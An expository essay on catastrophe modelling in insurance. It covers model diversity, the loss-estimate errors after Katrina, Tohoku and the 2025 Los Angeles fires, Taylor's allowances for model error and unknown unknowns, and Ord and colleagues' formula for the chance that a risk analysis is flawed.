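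The researchers compared industries that used one, two, three or four of these models. They simulated each industry 400 times over 333 years, with the same catastrophes in each comparison, and counted the events in which more than 10% of firms failed:

| Models in use | Standard case | No reinsurance | Half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
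| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

In the standard case, where firms held twice the capital their models required, going from one model to four cut these mass failures by 63%. Reinsurance helped slightly when all firms used the same model, but made mass failures more common when firms used several, because a reinsurer's failure can bring down its clients. Capital mattered more than diversity. When firms held only the required amount, an industry with four models had more than twice as many mass failures as a well-capitalised industry with one.

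According to INET Oxford, the researchers' university institute, using four models instead of one halved the number of uninsured risks, allowed 20% more insurers to survive and increased the capital available for new business by 50%. In the 2019 version, Heinrich and colleagues put the increase in the number of insurers at about 30%.

These figures depend on the generous assumption that each model has a different blind spot, so a catastrophe that surprises the users of one model never surprises the users of another. If all four models had underestimated the same region, adding models would have achieved little. Heinrich and colleagues also describe their setting as "entirely hypothetical" and did not calibrate it to a real market. The experiment does not provide independent support for the white paper either, since Amlin's successor, MS Amlin, funded it as part of the same research programme.

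The simulation does not test Taylor's proposal either, because no firm in it combines models. If every firm had averaged all four models, its estimate would have been about 1.6 times the true risk in each region, so no firm would have underestimated the risk. Real errors will not cancel so neatly. If every insurer blended the same three commercial models with similar weights, each might have a better estimate than before, but the industry would again have a single view of risk, including any error the three models share.

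### Why many insurers still use one model

Firms came to use fewer suppliers' models between 2011 and 2017, according to a survey by Bermuda's insurance regulator cited in the published version of Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021). The share using only one supplier's model rose from 39% to 59%, while the share using three fell from 21% to zero.

Cost is one reason for an insurer not to use a second model. The insurer would need another licence, and would also have to check the model against its own portfolio and train people to understand it. The working party adds that people inside a company gain little from using assumptions that differ from everyone else's. A manager who follows the usual model and turns out to be wrong has made the same mistake as many others.

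Regulation may also encourage insurers to rely on one model. Under Solvency II, the European rules that took effect in 2016, an insurer can use its own model to calculate its required capital if the regulator approves it. The insurer must document the model in detail and show that it uses the model in its main decisions, which the working party thinks discourages reliance on alternatives. Dickie Whitaker, the chief executive of Oasis, made a similar complaint in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, by the journalist Christopher Cundy. He said that the cost of getting several models approved and the lack of common platforms and standards had deterred insurers from using them. Whitaker has an interest in the matter, because Oasis exists to supply such a platform. The European regulator told Cundy that Solvency II does not discourage the use of several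 models, and that their quality matters as well as their number. The British regulator said that it tests insurers against a wider range of models than the dominant suppliers offer. The Bermuda figures don't show who is right, because Bermuda has its own rules and the share using one model was already rising before 2016.

More recently, Bradley has reported that modelling firms and some of their clients deal with disagreement between models by averaging, partly because regulators require relatively precise probabilities. There is growing evidence that insurers charge extra when the probabilities are in doubt, much as Taylor's reinsurers did with their 1% minimum. But Bradley finds little sign that they model the disagreement explicitly or have any procedure for managing it beyond averaging.

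## Losses that the models leave out

Every model on the market may leave out the same kind of loss. In late 2012 Taylor told a seminar of the International Underwriting Association that the models did not capture events as severe as Hurricane Katrina or the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami. According to Airmic's *Modelling* (2012), a report for corporate risk managers, he called the models valuable but "too coarse", and added: "Judgement is back, thank goodness."

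Taylor was right about Japan, where the models left out the earthquake and, in at least one case, the tsunami. The models did include hurricanes as strong as Katrina, but they left out much of what made Katrina's losses so large.

### Hurricane Katrina

None of the first estimates from the three main modelling firms, which PropertyCasualty360's *Guy Carpenter Summarizes Hurricane Katrina* (2005) collected, went above $26bn. Private insurers eventually paid $41.1bn, according to Insurance Journal's *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010). The firms revised their figures in the meantime:

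| Estimate | Insured loss ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Eqecat, first estimate | 9–16 |
| RMS, first estimate | 10–25 |
| AIR, first estimate | 12–26 |
| RMS, 2 September 2005, without the New Orleans flood | 20–35 |
| RMS, 9 September, with the flood | 40–60 |
| AIR, 28 September, with the flood | 26.1 |
| Paid by private insurers | 41.1 |

The levee failure was the largest omission. RMS attributed $15–25bn of its revised estimate to the flood (Insurance Journal, *New Orleans Flood Adds $15-$25B in Hurricane Katrina Insured Losses*, 2005). The midpoint of RMS's range rose by $32.5bn, and the flood accounts for only about $20bn of that. AIR Worldwide's final figure (2005) also included the flood but was still less than two-thirds of what insurers paid.

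Some of the error came from the insurers' own data. Nacif's *The final blow* describes a study in which AIR examined data from companies that together held more than half of the American property market. AIR doubted the replacement values that about 90% of these companies had supplied. Karen Clark, a pioneer of catastrophe modelling, says in Naik's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025) that the data on commercial buildings are still astonishingly poor.

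Repairs also cost more than expected, because a large disaster makes builders and materials scarce. Taylor notes in his 2008 chapter that insurers had allowed for some of this inflation, but far less than Katrina caused. Modern models adjust for it, but in *20 years after Hurricane Katrina, are insurers ready*, a 2025 article for the broker WTW, Boyd and Bannister consider the adjustment still fairly crude.

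Some people had foreseen such a flood. Richard Posner, whose chapter follows Taylor's in the 2008 book, cites an Army Corps of Engineers estimate that its annual probability was 0.33%, or 1 in 300. A government exercise called Hurricane Pam had also simulated water pouring over the levees. Insurers could have added a rough allowance for levee failure without any new science.

### The disasters of 2011

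The earthquake off the Tohoku region of Japan in March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0. RMS had assumed that this section of the fault could not produce an earthquake larger than magnitude 8.3, as two of its employees acknowledge in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response* (Tabucchi and Grossi, 2012). Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about eleven times as much energy as one of 8.3.

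AIR's earthquake model for Japan did not cover tsunamis, according to AIR Worldwide's *Tohoku Earthquake*, so the firm had to estimate the tsunami loss separately. Its revised estimate of $20–30bn included $8–10bn for the tsunami. Two years later, AIR Worldwide (2013) put the tsunami's share lower, at 15–25% of the insured loss.

Once RMS knew what had happened, its estimate of the total was fairly good. The separate parts were less accurate:

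| Type of insurance | RMS estimate, April 2011 (¥bn) | Reported a year later (¥bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, after the government's share | 330–460 | 670 |
| Co-operatives | 540–710 | 890 |
| Life insurance | 250–670 | 201 |
| Commercial and other | 630–1,000 | No full figure |
| Total | 1,750–2,840 | |

Tabucchi and Grossi write that the total was "tracking well". If commercial and other losses fell within their range, the total was between ¥2,391bn and ¥2,761bn, within its estimated range. But each of the three reported figures fell outside its own range. An insurer that covered only homes could not offset its unexpected losses with savings on life insurance. The estimate is also weak evidence about the model that insurers had used before the earthquake, because RMS drew up a special map of the flooded area and sent engineers to inspect the damage.

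Supply chain losses were even harder to model. Business interruption insurance pays for lost profits when damage closes a firm's own premises, and contingent business interruption insurance pays when damage closes a supplier's. Eqecat left contingent losses out of its Tohoku estimate. According to ProgramBusiness (2011), they are difficult to quantify without individual companies' records. Floods in Thailand later that year exposed the same weakness. At Taylor's 2012 seminar, another speaker, Craig Tillman, said that companies did not understand their own supply chains well enough to plan for such losses.

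### The Los Angeles fires

Modellers' estimates were closer for the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. RMS, by then part of Moody's, estimated an insured loss of $20–30bn and CoreLogic estimated $35–45bn, according to Insurance Journal's *Moody's RMS Adds to LA Fires Insured Loss Estimates* (2025). The trade publication Artemis gives estimates of $28bn from Karen Clark's firm and $28–35bn from Verisk, AIR's parent company. A year later, insurers had paid about $22.4bn and the expected total was around $40bn, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Lessons From LA Wildfires, One Year On* (2026).

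That total is a third above the top of RMS's range. Katrina's eventual loss was 64% above the top of RMS's first range. Omissions do not explain why the firms disagreed about Los Angeles. RMS had the lower estimate even though it included smoke damage and counted more fires than Verisk, which left out smoke and counted only the two largest fires (Carrier Management, 2025).

### Cost and frequency

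All these comparisons concern the cost of a disaster that has already happened. They do not show whether the models estimated its frequency correctly, and one disaster is very weak evidence of how often such disasters occur.

Insurance Business' *California wildfires a 1-in-35-year event for re/insurers* reports a calculation that the broker Gallagher Re made after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. It found that a fire threatening as much insured property should occur about once in 35 years. Suppose an earlier model had said once in 200 years, and the last 50 years contain exactly one such fire. The probability of this record is 35% if the higher frequency is right and 20% if the lower one is. Someone who first thought the two frequencies equally likely should now give the higher one a 64% chance of being right. Looking at 2025 alone would raise this to 85%, but it would be a mistake to choose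 the year because of its fires.

Insurers also face many kinds of disaster in many places. If an insurer covers 100 independent combinations of peril and region, at least one will produce a 1-in-200-year loss in 39% of years, even if the insurer has a perfect model of each. A list of recent shocks is therefore poor evidence that the models underestimate how often shocks occur.

A single event can, however, refute a model that gave it zero probability. Tohoku is a good example for Taylor because the RMS model included no magnitude 9.0 earthquake on that section of the fault, so nobody could attribute the earthquake to bad luck.

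### Three allowances

In his slides for the actuaries, Taylor proposes three additions to a modelled loss. He borrows their labels from Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who distinguished known unknowns from unknown unknowns.

Taylor's known unknowns are model inadequacies, where a model covers a peril but users know that it does so badly. His examples include the faults behind the earthquakes at Northridge, California, in 1994 and Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011. A more recent candidate is the supershear earthquake, in which the rupture travels along the fault faster than the shear waves it produces. In 2026 the insurer MS Amlin complained that models leave out these earthquakes, which it linked to two-thirds of recent industry losses (Evans, *Earthquake models fail to factor in events driving two-thirds of recent industry losses*, 2026).

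Taylor calls model exclusions "unknown knowns", meaning risks that somebody understands but the model omits. His examples are tsunamis, contingent business interruption and unusual policy conditions, and the New Orleans levees would fit too. Modellers now allow for some of these omissions themselves. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, Moody's RMS included "other non-modelled sources of loss" in its estimate, according to Global Reinsurance.

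Black swans, or unknown unknowns, are losses from causes that nobody has thought of. Nobody can list them, so Taylor suggests basing the allowance for them on "our track record of getting it wrong". He gives no method, but a crude one would be to divide actual losses by early estimates. This gives about 1.2 for Hurricane Andrew, using AIR's figure, and 2.5 for Katrina and 1.3 for Los Angeles, using the average of the firms' estimates. Using the median of these ratios would add 30% to modelled losses, and using the mean would add 67%.

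Neither figure is very reliable, because three famous disasters are a small and biased sample, and modellers have since corrected some of the faults those disasters revealed. An insurer could also count the same loss twice. Much of the error for Katrina came from the levees, so an insurer that has already added an allowance for levee failure should leave that part of the error out of the track record.

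### Risk outside the box

Taylor's 2012 handbook chapter puts these allowances into a wider programme of five proposals:

1. Estimate the risk from unknown unknowns.
2. Quantify model risk.
3. Use several measures and thresholds of risk.
4. Balance risk against reward.
5. Examine "Risk Outside the Box".

The first three are about assessing risk and the other two are about making decisions. Using several thresholds matters because two insurers can have the same 1-in-200 loss of $100m, while one would lose $110m in a 1-in-1,000 year and the other $500m. Balancing risk against reward guards against excessive precaution, which Taylor criticises along with complacency.

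Examining risk outside the box means asking what the whole assessment has missed. One way is a reverse stress test, which Taylor discussed with colleagues while writing the chapter. The insurer assumes that it has failed and works backwards to possible causes. Boyd and Bannister recommend starting from a near miss and imagining a worse outcome. In 2004 Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans before turning away, and an insurer could have asked what would have happened if it had hit the city. Boyd and Bannister also suggest using large language models to draft unfamiliar scenarios for experts to check.

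Taylor thought this work fit naturally into Solvency II, which requires insurers to produce an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). His slides start with the firm's objectives, then cover which risks threaten them and how much risk the firm will accept over what period. For each scenario, the firm should state both its probability and its confidence in that probability. An insurer might report a 1-in-300 chance of a New Orleans flood and add that it has little confidence in the figure. A single capital requirement doesn't show how confident the insurer is in the probability. The ORSA's weakness is that the insurer assesses itself, so a firm that had never thought about levees could write a long document without mentioning them.

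### A floor under small probabilities

Reinsurers allowed for unmodelled losses with a much simpler rule, "nothing is less than one on line", which sets a minimum price of $100,000 for a $10m layer.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a reason for having a minimum at all. The three were colleagues of Taylor's at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hillerbrand also wrote an unpublished paper on risk with him. They point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

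P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model estimates the annual chance of a loss at 1 in 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the chance of the loss is 1 in 50. The overall annual chance is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, or about 1 in 345. More than two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million.

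Applied to the $10m layer, with the same 10% and 1 in 50, the formula gives these results:

| Modelled chance of total loss | Expected loss from the model | Expected loss allowing for error | One-on-line minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 500 | $20,000 | $38,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $2,000 | $21,800 | $100,000 |

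The formula also sets a minimum price, because the possibility of error adds $20,000 however small the modelled chance of loss. To justify a full $100,000 for the 1-in-500 layer, an underwriter would need to believe there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the model is wrong and a 1-in-20 chance of loss if it is. Those assumptions are rather pessimistic, given that the price also has to cover expenses and capital. The underwriters' rule also adds nothing to the price of the 1-in-100 layer, although the model could be just as wrong about that layer.

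The 10% and the 1 in 50 are hard to find. Ord and colleagues look for the first kind of number in records of human error. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results. These figures show that error rates of one in a billion are absurd, but they are of little use for judging a hurricane model, and many of the errors were harmless.

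They also suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. The limit of 8.3 on the Japanese fault was arguably a failure of theory, and the missing levees were a failure of modelling. If an insurer gave the three parts probabilities of 99%, 93% and 98%, the chance that everything was right would be about 90%, leaving the 10% chance that something was wrong. An insurer could base the 93% on how often past disasters have exposed a serious omission.

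The 1 in 50 is harder to estimate, because it is the chance of a loss when one's best account of that loss has failed. An insurer can fall back on a cruder estimate, such as how often losses of that size have hit the whole market. Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little evidence for making such an estimate about the end of the world. The overall chance of loss depends heavily on the figures chosen. With a 5% chance of error and a 1-in-200 chance of loss in that case, the 1-in-1,000 chance of loss becomes 1 in 833. If the chance of error is 20% and the chance of loss in that case is 1 in 20, it becomes 1 in 93.

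Ord and colleagues argue that a faulty model is more likely to understate an extremely low risk than to overstate it, because almost any alternative estimate would be higher. This argument works well for a risk of one in a billion but less well for insurance, where a model that gives a loss a 1-in-10 chance could easily be wrong in either direction. If the alternative were 1 in 50, the formula would reduce the estimate.

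### Why trust judgement?

All of these allowances depend on judgement. In 2005, underwriters knew about Ivan and could have learned of the engineers' warnings, yet few seem to have charged for the risk that New Orleans would flood. Boyd and Bannister blame availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to events that come easily to mind. Underwriters who distrust a model and rely on their own judgement may leave out different losses.

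David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch, whose 2011 paper on deep uncertainty Taylor quotes, object to answering the limits of a model with a more complicated model, because any calculation of uncertainty inside it rests on further assumptions that may be wrong. They want an outside view of the whole modelling effort, a clear record of where its assumptions came from, and open acknowledgement of the role of judgement, though they do not suggest that judgement is free of bias. Somebody at RMS had to decide that 8.3 was the largest credible earthquake, and insurers who used the model accepted that judgement too. An insurer that knew where the number came from could at least have questioned it.

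Erica Thompson's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of Model Land* (2024) explains why data cannot replace judgement. A good fit to past losses is not enough, because other plausible models may fit equally well and the future may differ from the past. Somebody has to judge how far past success is a guide, using knowledge from outside the model. Thompson proposes checking that judgement for consistency. If an insurer rejects a model after an extreme loss, the rejection should be consistent with the confidence it had in the model when it set its prices.

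If the 1-in-1,000 loss happens next year, Ord and colleagues' formula implies that an insurer that had given the model a 10% chance of being wrong should raise this to 69%. One that had said 1% should raise it to 17%, and would have good reason to keep the model. An insurer that had priced as though the model were certainly right could not consistently discard it. Writing down the figure in advance prevents the insurer from later claiming to have given a different one, but it does not make the original figure any better.

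Insurers increasingly combine models with their own research and underwriting judgement, according to Insurance Business' *Catastrophe models have become the starting point, not the answer* (2026). That shows Taylor's view has become more popular, but a fair test of it would compare the losses of insurers that adjust their models with those of insurers that don't.

### Global catastrophic risks

The case for judgement is strongest where there is no record of losses. Taylor writes in his 2008 chapter that with emerging risks there is little or no evidence for choosing between models or their parameters. He wonders whether some of these risks can be described by any probability distribution. His main examples are biotechnology and nanotechnology, though he also includes machine intelligence in a list of risks that business overlooks. Insurance works best when there are past claims, legal precedent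 and enough capital to pay the losses, none of which exist for global catastrophes.

Taylor nonetheless concludes that the history of insurance suggests "we should have a go". He would first think through causes and consequences, often in rough categories such as low, medium and high, and only then estimate probabilities, sizes and uncertainties.

The history of insurance supports Taylor's argument less than he suggests. Hurricane Andrew persuaded insurers to take the models seriously, Katrina led modellers to add the New Orleans levees, and AIR modelled tsunamis after the Tohoku earthquake. Each improvement followed a disaster that the industry survived, and nobody can count on learning from a global catastrophe in the same way.

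But people can sometimes find such errors without a disaster. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists argued that it could not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without doing so. Ord and colleagues report that the collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. For future assessments, Ord and colleagues recommend having independent teams repeat the calculations and a separate team argue that the danger is real.
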